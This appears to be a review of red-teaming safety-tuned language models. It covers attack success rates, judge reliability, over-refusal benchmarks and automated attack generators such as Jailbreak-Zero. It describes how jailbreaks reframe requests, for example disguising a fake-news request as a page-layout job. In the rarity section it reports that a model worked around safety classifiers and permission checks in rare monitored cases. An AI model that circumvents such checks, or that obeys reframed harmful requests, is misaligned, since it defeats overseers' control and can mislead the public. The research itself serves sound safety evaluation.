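# Adversarial testing of safety-tuned language models when labelled failures are scarce

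## What safety tuning changes and why labelled failures are scarce

Adversarial testing of a language model means giving the model inputs that are likely to make it misbehave and recording whether it does. It is also called red teaming, a term from computer security, where a red team plays the attacker. The model being tested is called the target model. Commercial chat assistants typically go through safety tuning, which follows the initial training on text and teaches the model to refuse or redirect requests that its developer's policy forbids. Safety tuning works well enough that few failures remain, which makes testing harder because testers need examples of failure to count and learn from.

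In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to "break" a classifier of offensive language by writing offensive messages that it marked as safe. They then retrained the classifier on those messages and asked the workers to break it again. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write the attacks instead. OpenAI now builds dedicated attacker models such as GPT-Red, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives test results against them. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from a software-security foundation, describes eight phases from planning to remediation.

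### How developers tune a model for safety

The simplest method is imitation. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model to produce the refusal. A small amount of this data improves safety, but *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, as summarised in *RISA* (2026), found that too much makes the model refuse safe requests as well.

Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant so that its responses score highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the assistant on the compared pairs without a separate reward model.

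A newer method trains models on written policies. OpenAI used a version called deliberative alignment for its o1 and o3 models. Developers place the relevant policy text before a request, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and record the reasoning and the answer. A judge model with access to the policy filters out unsafe answers. Developers then train the assistant to reproduce the recorded reasoning and answer from the original request, without the policy text, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

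Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, added a different reward on top of this for GPT-5. Each response gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r = h · s*. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a detailed answer that plainly violates the policy has *s* = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A curt refusal with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1. A refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative might get 0.6, so training would favour it over the curt one.

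All of these methods train on requests that somebody thought to include, and the model can learn something narrower than the policy. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace needless refusals to "refusal triggers", cues in the wording of the training requests that the model comes to associate with refusing, so that it refuses harmless requests containing them. Testers worry about the reverse case, where the model may answer a harmful request that lacks the cue. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which o3 received two requests for the same technical data about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which was blunter.

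One pair of requests is only an illustration. To measure rates, Yuan and colleagues ran about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (ones with a plausible innocent purpose and a harmful one) and by 10 points on openly malicious prompts. But those two models differ in many ways besides safety training. In a second pair of models that differed only in safety training, the new method helped on dual-use prompts and made little difference on malicious ones. The failures also became milder. A grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses to biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A milder failure is probably closer to the policy's boundary, which would make it harder to label with confidence.

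No known tuning method removes the problem. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. None of the methods met all three of the paper's criteria: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

Safety-tuned models still fail, but ordinary test questions seldom expose the failures. Anthropic (2026) gave its Claude Haiku 5.5 model 300 harmful election-related requests, such as requests to spread false voting information, and the model handled all of them safely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single harmful requests. On the consumer site, which uses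 a system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. OpenAI found its standard tests "relatively saturated" and built a harder set around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. It warns that error rates on that set do not represent average traffic. Hard cases give adversarial testers failures to study, but the resulting failure rate does not describe ordinary use.

### One adversarial test from start to finish

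A policy might say, "The assistant does not write fabricated news reports that a reader could take for real ones." Real policies in this area have a weaker basis than this invented example suggests. The position paper *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law* calls guidance on when providers should restrict disinformation underdeveloped.

The tester begins with a seed, an example used to develop further tests. Here the seed is a plain request for a fake news story falsely announcing that a town library has closed for good. The target model passes this ordinary test question by declining and offering a story clearly marked as fiction instead.

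A person or an attacker model then rewrites the request, keeping the goal of getting a believable false report about the library but changing the setting. The request is now part of a page-layout job that needs an article to fill a column, and it no longer mentions anything fake. The target writes four paragraphs with a dateline and a quotation from an invented council official, and does not label them as fake.

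A judge then reads the request and the response and applies the failure criterion, the rule for deciding which responses count as failures. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. In this case, the judge labels the response a failure because a reader who came across the text elsewhere would take it for news. Another judge might call it harmless filler, and researchers argue over criteria of this kind.

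The judge's verdicts are then used to calculate the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose the tester has 50 seeds, each with its own goal, and rewrites each one four ways, for 200 attempts. The judge marks six attempts as successful, and they cover five different goals. The ASR is 3% per attempt and 10% per goal. Both figures are correct, so an ASR is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which one it reports. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines ASR per attempt and warns that the rate measured in one session may differ in the next.

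Anthropic's tests with longer conversations follow the same steps on a larger scale. Policy experts specify a synthetic user's persona, objectives and tactics. A Claude model writes that user's messages, and a rubric is used to judge whether the target behaved appropriately throughout the conversation. The suite on influence operations has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, and partial help counts as a failure.

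Longer conversations can reveal far more failures than single requests do. In the suicide and self-harm tests, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt handled 99.30% of the risky single requests safely but behaved appropriately in only 60% of the conversations (±14 points). Some of that gap must come from stricter scoring, since one bad turn can fail a whole conversation. Still, testing only single requests would have given the wrong impression of the model's safety.

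### Rarity: too few events to count

Suppose a model fails once in every 10,000 responses, and a tester draws 1,000 requests at random from ordinary use. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or 9.5%. The tester will usually find none, even though the same model would produce about 100 failures in a million uses.

| Random tests or uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
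|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | nearly 100% |

These proportions are realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed use at billions of queries a day. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards), it caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions. That figure excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

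Two different models can also have the same average failure rate of one in 10,000. In one, every request has that chance of a bad response. In the other, one request in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do. A tester who tries 1,000 random requests once each can't tell the models apart, because the chance of seeing a failure is 9.5% either way. The tester can find a failure in the first model by resampling any request enough times, but in the second model they have to find a request that fails.

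Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and each gets one response, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). They find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which is a decent reason to search for such queries rather than sample at random.

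### Cost: too few trusted labels to check a judge

A competent person has to confirm that a suspicious response is a failure. Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red teaming as slow and expensive work for skilled people. The human check in the safe-completions study used 2,000 prompts with three to five reviewers each, so at least 6,000 reviews, and covered only illicit behaviour. The automatic grader in the same study graded four responses to each of roughly 9,000 prompts, or about 36,000 responses per model.

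Testers rely on automatic judges for this reason, but they need trusted labels to check a judge's accuracy. Suppose 1% of responses are real failures and an expert labels 500 responses at random. About five will be failures. If the judge flags four of the five, its estimated true positive rate (the share of real failures it flags) is 80%, but a single changed verdict would move that to 60% or 100%. The 500 labels include too few failures to show how reliably the judge detects them.

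The effort of labelling can keep labelled failures scarce even where failures are common. Anthropic's grading of single requests, which is deliberately conservative, flagged about one in twenty of Fable 5.1's responses without a system prompt. Many of the flagged responses refused the explicit request and discouraged drug use, but then gave closely related procedural detail. There is no easy way to decide which of these responses count as failures.

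### Novelty: no examples from which to train a classifier

Some failures belong to a category that nobody has labelled, so a classifier has no examples to learn from. To measure the effect, Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 offensive messages that crowdworkers wrote freely and another 3,000 that workers wrote to fool a classifier, then trained classifiers of the same design on each set. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with the true positive rate; a perfect score is 100.

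The classifier trained on ordinary examples scored 88.0 on ordinary offensive messages and 41.8 on the adversarial ones. On the third and last round of attacks alone, it scored 13.7. Training on adversarial examples raised the overall adversarial score to 67.6. In a sample of the ordinary messages, 13% contained profanity. The adversarial messages were just as offensive, but a sample from the first round of attacks contained no profanity and relied more on negation and figurative language.

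The 67.6 somewhat overstates that classifier's performance, since it trained on messages from the same three rounds that supplied the test. The experiment is also old, and its target was a small classifier of offensive text, not a chat assistant. A language model can now judge responses against a written policy without training examples, as OpenAI's graders do. That helps when the policy covers the category of failure, but if nobody has thought of the category yet, the policy won't cover it, and any judge that applies the policy will pass the response.

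### What each kind of study can show

Evidence on adversarial testing comes from several kinds of study, and they answer different questions.

- Conceptual analysis can reveal that two tests count different things under one name, but it cannot tell anyone how often either thing happens.
- Experiments in generating tests show which methods find failures in a particular model on a particular budget; when a method finds nothing, the failures may simply lie where it did not look.
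- Experiments on judges give several judges the same responses and measure how far their verdicts differ, which leaves open who is right unless there are trusted labels to compare against.
- Statistical theory supplies confidence bounds, limits on how high the failure rate could still be after a run of clean tests, and these hold only if the tests resemble the use that they stand for.
- Estimates of rare events extend a pattern from a small test to a much larger deployment, and go wrong if the pattern changes somewhere beyond the data.
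- Models with planted failures serve as positive controls: researchers know the failure is there and can measure how often a test procedure finds it, though a natural failure may be easier or harder to find than a planted one.
- Studies of human testers show what people find and where they disagree, for the people whom the researchers happened to recruit.
- Observation of models in use is the only direct evidence of how often failures occur in practice, and it misses whatever the monitors and the users fail to notice.

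## Conceptual studies: what counts as a failure

An attack success rate describes only the particular attempts someone made. People who quote one usually use it to support a broader claim, such as that one model is safer than another or that a new attack beats an old one. Conceptual studies examine this inference and often find that the people making it never defined success.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) compare an attack success rate (ASR) to a survival rate in a medical trial. Suppose 65% of trial patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about future patients, so they read the 65% as an estimate of the survival rate in some wider population. On their account, an ASR likewise estimates an "attack success probability", α, which has no definite value until someone specifies what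 it is the probability of.

### A threat model in three parts

Chouldechova and colleagues write it down as a threat model with three components, (*s*, *D*, *C*).

- *s* is the success criterion. It takes a response and the harmful request behind it, and returns 1 for a real failure and 0 for anything else. Where a company policy governs the matter, *s* is the verdict of an expert who applies that policy correctly.
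- *D* is the distribution of goals: which harmful requests attackers bring, and in what proportions.
- *C* is the conditions, such as what attackers know, what they can spend, and whether they can develop an attack on the target model itself or only on a different one.

In the simplest case the attacker sends each request *P* once, unaltered, and the target returns a response *L(P)*. Then

α = Pr[ *s*(*L(P)*; *P*) = 1 ], with *P* drawn at random from *D*.

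Testers can't compute this because they have neither *s* nor *D*. Instead, they compute the share of a list of test requests for which a judge *J* returns 1, although the conclusion they want to draw is about *s*. In the example of the fake library closure, the 50 seeds stood in for *D*, and the judge's opinion about what a reader would take for news stood in for *s*.

Two ASRs can be meaningfully compared only if they meet two conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues call one of them conceptual coherence, which means that the two numbers must measure quantities worth comparing. For example, two-year survival on a new drug should not be compared with three-year survival on the old one. One well-known jailbreaking paper made a similar mistake when it compared the best of 392 sampled responses with a single response from a rival method and credited the difference to its own method. Comparisons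 between kinds of harm often have the same problem. If a model has a higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech, the adult-content requests may simply have been easier. The comparison becomes reasonable if each set of requests reflects what real users send.

The other condition is measurement validity, which requires each ASR to be an accurate estimate of its own α. Unrepresentative test requests and judge errors can both make the estimate inaccurate. If two models each fail on half the requests, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both, their ASRs can still come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first model and misses more failures on the second.

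Using the same procedure everywhere does not guarantee a valid test. A test of toxic speech for Canada, for example, needs one definition but different procedures in English and French. A precise definition can also be useless for measuring safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts a response as a failure if it contains the word "hibiscus", which a judge could apply without error.

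### Requests, responses, conversations and actions

A tester also has to decide whether to label requests or responses. Labelling requests takes less work, since one label can be reused for every model that receives the request, but it doesn't show what the model did. Labelling responses is more informative, provided the judge also sees the request. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave OpenAI's moderation classifier only the response and found that it flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

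Some harm builds up over several turns, with no single response bad enough to count as a failure. In such cases, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, want judges to classify the whole trajectory, including anything the model did with tools. In their example, a model may safely generate and save a sensitive image, and an email tool has many innocent uses, but emailing that image to certain people does harm. Judges may also need context from outside the transcript. For example, saving a password in the browser is fine on a personal computer but a bad idea on a public one.

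*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls for even broader testing that covers "second-order effects", such as changes in how users behave over time. Measuring these effects would require studying the users, because labels on transcripts could not capture them.

### Four criteria and one silly news story

Researchers use at least four different rules for calling a response a failure, often without saying which. Wan and colleagues describe a response that counts as a failure under some of these rules but not others. An attacked model, asked for fake news, writes a plainly joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and adds that the story is untrue.

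| Criterion | Question for the judge | Verdict on the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refusal | Is there no refusal in the response? | Failure |
| Compliance | Did the model do what the request asked? | Arguable |
| Policy | Does the response break a written rule? | Depends on the rule |
| Harm | Could the output plausibly cause harm? | Probably not a failure |

The non-refusal verdict comes from lexical matching, which searches the response for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Wan and colleagues used a list of 37 phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "unethical", but also "never" and "is not". The same joke would have counted as a refusal if the model had worded its disclaimer as "this is not a real story".

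A literal-minded judge could say the model complied because it was asked for fake news and wrote some, while a stricter judge would require the story to pass for news. In a similar case from the experiments, a model answered a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The HarmBench classifier, which checks for an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, treated the story as parody.

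The policy verdict depends on whether and how the policy mentions misinformation. The invented rule about the library story covers reports that a reader could take for real, so it would allow the Tesla joke, but a flat ban on writing false news might not. Two safety classifiers flagged the pirate story for violence, although violence was not the focus of the request.

A model can avoid refusing and still not comply. In one of the annotation examples from Wan and colleagues, the model agrees to a bomb-making request and then supplies a recipe for sauce. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, in a test with 100 unsafe prompts, Anthropic's models often pointed users towards support resources instead of refusing outright. The automatic classifier coded those responses as "engaging", so the models' refusal rates looked low even though the responses did not comply. Developers now train for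 this kind of answer, as OpenAI did with safe completions in GPT-5, so counting every non-refusal as a failure will increasingly penalise behaviour that the developer wanted.

The compliance and harm criteria can also lead to different labels, since a model can follow a request faithfully and produce something too weak to hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues choose between the two criteria according to the severity of the request. For weapons, hacking or serious violence, a response counts as a successful attack if the model agrees and supplies steps, even if they would not work. For fake news, defamation or insults, the content has to be capable of causing harm, and obvious jokes and clearly labelled fiction don't count. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires annotators to decide which requests are severe. It also assumes that they can judge the response correctly. A programmer can see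 whether a code snippet would run, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

### Where published studies get their criteria

In June 2025, Wan and colleagues also searched the main publication venues for language processing, human-computer interaction and machine learning. They found 433 papers and kept the 76 that red-teamed text-based language models or agents. Of those, 66 reported an attack success rate (ASR). Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, while 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judge model, and 23 gave none. A few papers combined approaches.

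The pattern was similar for the list of harms to test. Most papers (53) reused an existing taxonomy, while four proposed a new one and 19 had none. The borrowed material is varied, and includes the usage policies of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as the 2019 "Build it Break it Fix it" data on offensive chat.

Borrowing a criterion makes studies easier to compare, but the problem is that the criterion often comes built into a judging tool. Trained classifiers judged responses in 39 of the papers, and language models did so in 35. One of the judge prompts that Wan and colleagues reproduce requests a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 but provides no definitions and omits the original request. When Wan and colleagues ran eight judges from this literature on identical responses, the judges gave different attack success rates (ASRs).

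The review covers papers presented as red teaming that appeared at major venues, so it misses industry reports and much of the jailbreaking literature. One of two coders coded each paper, then both checked the results together, and there is no figure for how often they would have agreed independently. Still, five papers out of 76 is few enough that some miscoding would not change the overall finding.

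### "Harmful" requests that are not harmful

Even a good judge can't make a test valid if its requests were never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that another team had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. That team had drawn 16 categories of violation from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and written ten prompts for each. A suspiciously large share of the prompts succeeded without any jailbreak, between 31% and 52% depending on the model, and in some categories the figure reached 80% to 94%.

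In the adult-content category, for example, one prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. A model that answers them doesn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

The political category is harder, and Chouldechova and colleagues went through it prompt by prompt. The original team had reported an ASR above 80% there on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and called this surprising because OpenAI explicitly banned political activities. Under the policy that was probably in force, users could not "perform or facilitate" political campaigning or lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographics. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one prompt would clearly violate this policy, that seven prompts were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless.

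Much of the difficulty is in the wording. Eight of the ten prompts begin with "Can you" or "Could you", and a model that replies "yes" has described its abilities without campaigning for anyone. Two of the borderline prompts ask for campaign materials or emails for different demographic groups but leave out the word "political", so they could reasonably be requests for marketing. When another borderline prompt asked for help building an AI system for lobbying, Meta's Llama 3 replied with an outline too thin to help anyone who lacked the skills already. Whether that "facilitates" lobbying depends on how much help the word implies. Even the one clear violation, a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, is clear only because the policy covers facilitating, since the user would do the targeting.

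The audit's own labels are inconsistent, sometimes applying to the request and sometimes to the response. Both "clearly harmless" prompts ask for campaign help, one for policy proposals and the other for a flood of social media posts. They were labelled harmless because Llama 3 asked for more details before writing anything, though Chouldechova and colleagues concede that a second turn might well produce a violation. Llama 3 also asked for details after the request for materials aimed at demographic groups, yet that prompt was labelled borderline. Another reader could label two or three of the ten differently, but it is hard to see how anyone could read all ten as clear violations, as the reported ASR requires.

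### Refusing a legitimate request

A model that refuses everything can satisfy every criterion so far, but it would be useless. Testers therefore also count over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request, as a failure.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard example. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use figures of speech ("kill time") or words with two meanings, some have a harmless target (killing weeds), and some ask about historical events or the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". These help identify models that do well on the safe questions by answering anything.

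Annotators put each response into one of three classes. Any direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, even if the answer is wrong. A response that declines or only offers an alternative is a full refusal. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. A partial refusal mixes the two, for instance by condemning "killing time" and then suggesting things to do at the airport.

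In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. For example, it declined to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions, mostly those about fictional characters. An early Mistral model refused almost none of them, but it complied with even the most unsafe questions.

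Those rates are out of date. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent thousands of prompts from public over-refusal suites to six commercial models in August 2026 and found the classic suites nearly saturated. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that, on the company's own prompts, Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests and gave harmless responses to 98.76% of violating ones. The trade-off remains, though. Anthropic found that its later Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

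Over-refusal needs a separate criterion and usually a separate judge. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a harm classifier will correctly label the refusal of a harmless question "safe" and so miss the failure. They search for refusal phrases instead. This method is crude and misjudges fake-news jokes, but it is reasonable here because the aim is to detect whether the model refused.

Definitions still vary. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) scores XSTest with a written rule that counts a response as compliance if it directly provides the requested information. That rule appears to make the airport answer compliance rather than a partial refusal. Some providers also run a classifier that blocks a request regardless of what the model would have said, and Jordan logs those blocks separately. The user sees a refusal in either case, but retraining the model would fix only the refusals that come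 from the model itself.

### Whose rules to test against

If *s* is the expert verdict under some set of rules, somebody has to choose the rules. Wang and colleagues, who work at the data-labelling company Scale AI, argue that red teamers should start from the safety specification of a particular product, because no definition of harmful behaviour suits every use. An assistant for novelists may need to write scenes that a children's maths tutor should not. A product's tools, interface and intended audience can also make a safe model dangerous or a worrying response harmless. A specification turns a vague aim like "financial misuse" into something a tester can try to cause and recognise. Where no specification exists, they recommend that researchers infer a plausible one and test against that.

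This view has institutional support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places red teaming under verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes a looser approach, in which earlier policy problems, expected uses and threat models guide what testers look at.

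The objection is that a specification reflects its owner's concerns. According to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, the purpose of red teaming varies with who performs it, and commercial developers may be thinking mainly of product safety, which can include regulatory compliance. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which shares two authors with the review of 76 papers, argues that social values and disciplinary priorities shape red teaming. The field inherited a view of harm from computer security as something that hostile attackers inflict, which leaves out the everyday problems of ordinary and varied users. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) makes a related argument for involving social scientists. Specialists also disagree on the boundaries, and Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that the term itself has no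 settled meaning. They also use "dissentive risks" for outcomes that people contest, a class in which Chouldechova and colleagues put stereotyping and hate speech.

Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They want testers to probe beyond the specification, since its drafters could not have anticipated every threat. Their example is a product with no proper hate-speech policy that refuses some hateful content and amplifies the rest. But a tester who reports that as a failure must be using some standard other than the specification. In their section on alternative views, they allow that research into AI's risks to society should adopt an explicit normative framework, but warn that people will not agree on one.

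The product-first position is stronger for a developer deciding what to fix, because two testers with the same document can check each other's verdicts. It is much weaker for comparing companies. If one product permits what another forbids, each ASR uses a different *s*, and the company with the laxer rules gets the lower ASR. The product-first position also doesn't help with novel failures.

### Tests that only need one failure

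Much red teaming looks for failures without trying to measure how often they occur. A tester who gets a model to do something plainly unacceptable has shown that it can happen, and the developer can start on a fix. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such "existence proofs" from their argument about comparing attack success rates, and say that this kind of testing is valuable for finding problems nobody had thought of.

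Wang and colleagues give another reason to distrust failure rates from red teaming. A red team that makes one successful attack and stops will report a 100% failure rate. If the same team also tries 99 attacks that don't work, it will report 1%, though the model is equally vulnerable in both cases. A single set of bioweapon instructions may also matter more than a hundred minor policy violations, but an unweighted rate counts every failure equally.

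An existence proof still needs *s*, at least for the one response it presents, because the sauce recipe is not evidence that a model will give instructions for a bomb. It also needs realistic conditions if the claim is that actual attackers could do the same. It does not need *D*, which is a considerable advantage when nobody knows what attackers will ask for.

### Why the definition matters more when failures are few

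Safety tuning removes the clear failures first, so the failure rate of a tuned model depends heavily on whether borderline responses count. If 1,000 responses from a safety-tuned model include five clear failures and ten borderline responses that only a looser rule would count, switching to the looser rule triples the failure rate, from 0.5% to 1.5%. For an untuned model with 500 clear failures and the same ten borderline responses, the rate would rise from 50% to 51%.

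The labels from Wan and colleagues show how much a policy's wording can change the attack success rate (ASR). Among 1,040 responses to one attack, they counted 48 successes, an ASR of 4.6%. At least 23 of the 48 answered requests for misinformation. If the policy had no sentence about misinformation, the same responses would yield at most 25 successes, an ASR of 2.4% or lower. In the political prompts, deleting the words "or facilitate" from the policy would undermine the one clear violation and weaken the case against several of the borderline ones.

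OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since the 160-prompt study was published, so the audit had to use an archived version. Labels made under an old policy may be wrong under the new one, and a judge that agreed with them may now be consistently wrong too. Some errors will also change direction. If a revised policy permits campaign emails, a model that still refuses to write them goes from passing the safety test to failing the over-refusal test.

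## Experiments that write tests from policies, recipes and a few seeds

When a company rewrites its policy or releases a new model, testers have no labelled failures of that model under that policy. Several research groups have tried to build tests using only the policy text, a language model that can write requests, and perhaps a few examples.

### Early methods: generated questions and recipes

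The basic method comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues. They gave a language model an instruction or a few example questions and had it write many new questions. The target chatbot, based on DeepMind's Gopher model, answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. In other runs, the attacker model held conversations with the chatbot. Some of the attacker's lines were mild ("That's a bit harsh"), so a tester who screened out such lines would miss some failures.

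This method requires no newly labelled failures because the classifier's training data already contains labels. The tester can generate a huge number of questions and keep those whose answers the classifier flags, or use the classifier's outputs to train the attacker. But a classifier of offensive language would not flag the fake report about the library closing, since nothing in it is rude.

AART, which Google researchers published in 2023, uses a recipe to get more variety. A language model helps to list sensitive concepts, regions of the world, tasks and output formats, then writes test requests for combinations of them. For example, 20 concepts, 10 regions, 5 tasks and 4 formats would give 4,000 combinations. One might produce a request to write a newspaper article with false news about public services in rural Wales. Writing the requests takes no labelled failures, though somebody still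 has to judge the responses. The recipe also lets a tester see when a listed region has no requests, but not when a concept is missing from the list.

### Starting without a classifier

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that relying on a ready-made classifier skips the hard part of red teaming, which is working out how to recognise bad outputs. They reason that if developers can already do this easily, they can filter those outputs out, and red teaming adds little. That is a bit too strong, since filters make mistakes that attackers can look for, but the objection is fair for novel failures.

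Their method has three steps:

1. Explore. Sample many outputs from the target, group similar ones into clusters, and draw evenly from the clusters so that common outputs don't crowd out unusual ones.
2. Establish. Have people choose a set of labels and apply them to the sample, then train classifiers on the result.
3. Exploit. Use reinforcement learning to train another model to write prompts. It earns a reward when the classifiers think the target's output is bad, and a further reward when the prompts in a batch differ from each other.

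In the main experiment, they looked for false statements by an early GPT-3 model. They asked the model for interesting facts, filtered out text that didn't look like a factual claim, and paid contractors to label 20,000 statements as true or false by common knowledge. Each statement got two independent labels, for a total of 40,000 judgements. The team also changed its definition of failure after looking at the outputs. Many statements were opinions, or too vague or obscure to judge, so the team added a "neither" label. For example, "Rainforests are amazing places" counted as neither, while "The child of identical twins is also a twin" counted as false.

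Of the statements, 60% were labelled true, 22% false and 18% neither. The two annotators agreed on only 60.5%. In 11.7% of cases, one said true and the other said false, a high rate for a task meant to involve obvious falsehoods.

For comparison, Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on CREAK, an existing set of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false. The attack on that classifier failed because the prompt writer learned to produce toxic nonsense, which the classifier labelled false with high confidence. With the new three-label classifier, the prompts turned to US politics, and the responses touched on subjects common in misinformation. A response about Obama or Russia can still be true, so this is better evidence that the attack kept to claims about the world than that it found falsehoods. The new classifiers also labelled about 30% of the original sample false, while human labellers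 marked 22% false.

Casper and colleagues tested the reward for variety in a smaller experiment on GPT-2-xl, using a toxicity classifier instead of human labellers. Fewer than 1% of 80,000 sampled sentences were toxic, compared with 31% of outputs under attack. When they removed the reward, the attacker produced prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the outputs were toxic.

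This solves the problem of novel failures, but it took 40,000 judgements and doesn't solve the problem of rare ones. The 20,000 statements contained about 4,400 false ones, which is plenty to train on. If the model had failed once in 10,000 statements, the same sample would have contained about two failures.

### Jailbreak-Zero: tests from written policies

In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University skip the exploration and give the attacker the policy. They object to tests built on fixed lists of harmful behaviours, because a list can't cover every risk and a developer can train a model to refuse exactly the items on it. Their tests start from the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers. Each category is described in a paragraph, so testers can add a new risk by writing another. The elections category, for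 example, covers factually incorrect information about how, when and where to vote.

In the basic version, an attacker model (Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters) reads one policy and writes 20,000 requests meant to make a model break it. The attacker gets no list of tricks from human experts. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, answers every request five times, and Llama Guard 3 judges the answers. A request counts as successful only if all five answers break the policy, so a request with an elicitation probability of 0.8 would succeed only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time.

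Human labels serve only to check the judge. Reviewers read the responses to 140 successful requests and found at least one harmful response for 118 of them, or 84%. For the other 22, the judge had flagged all five responses and the reviewers agreed with none of the flags. Sampling five times keeps a request from counting as successful because of one unusual response, but it doesn't correct for a judge that repeats the same mistake.

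Hu and colleagues report three measures besides the attack success rate (ASR):

- Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the requests succeed, after they discard near-duplicates.
- Diversity is the average number of distinct topics per policy among up to 1,000 successful requests.
- Fidelity compares the requests with real ones. A small language model, tuned on prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, measures perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to that model. Fidelity is the perplexity of real prompts divided by that of the generated ones, averaged over policies. A score of 1 would mean that the two are equally predictable.

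These measures pull against each other, as the results on Llama 3.1 8B show.

| Attacker | Policies covered, of 14 | Average ASR per request | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to change the topic of a known success | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Untrained, steered towards users' wording | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Fine-tuned for success | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
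| Fine-tuned for success and variety | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Fine-tuned for success, variety and users' wording | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

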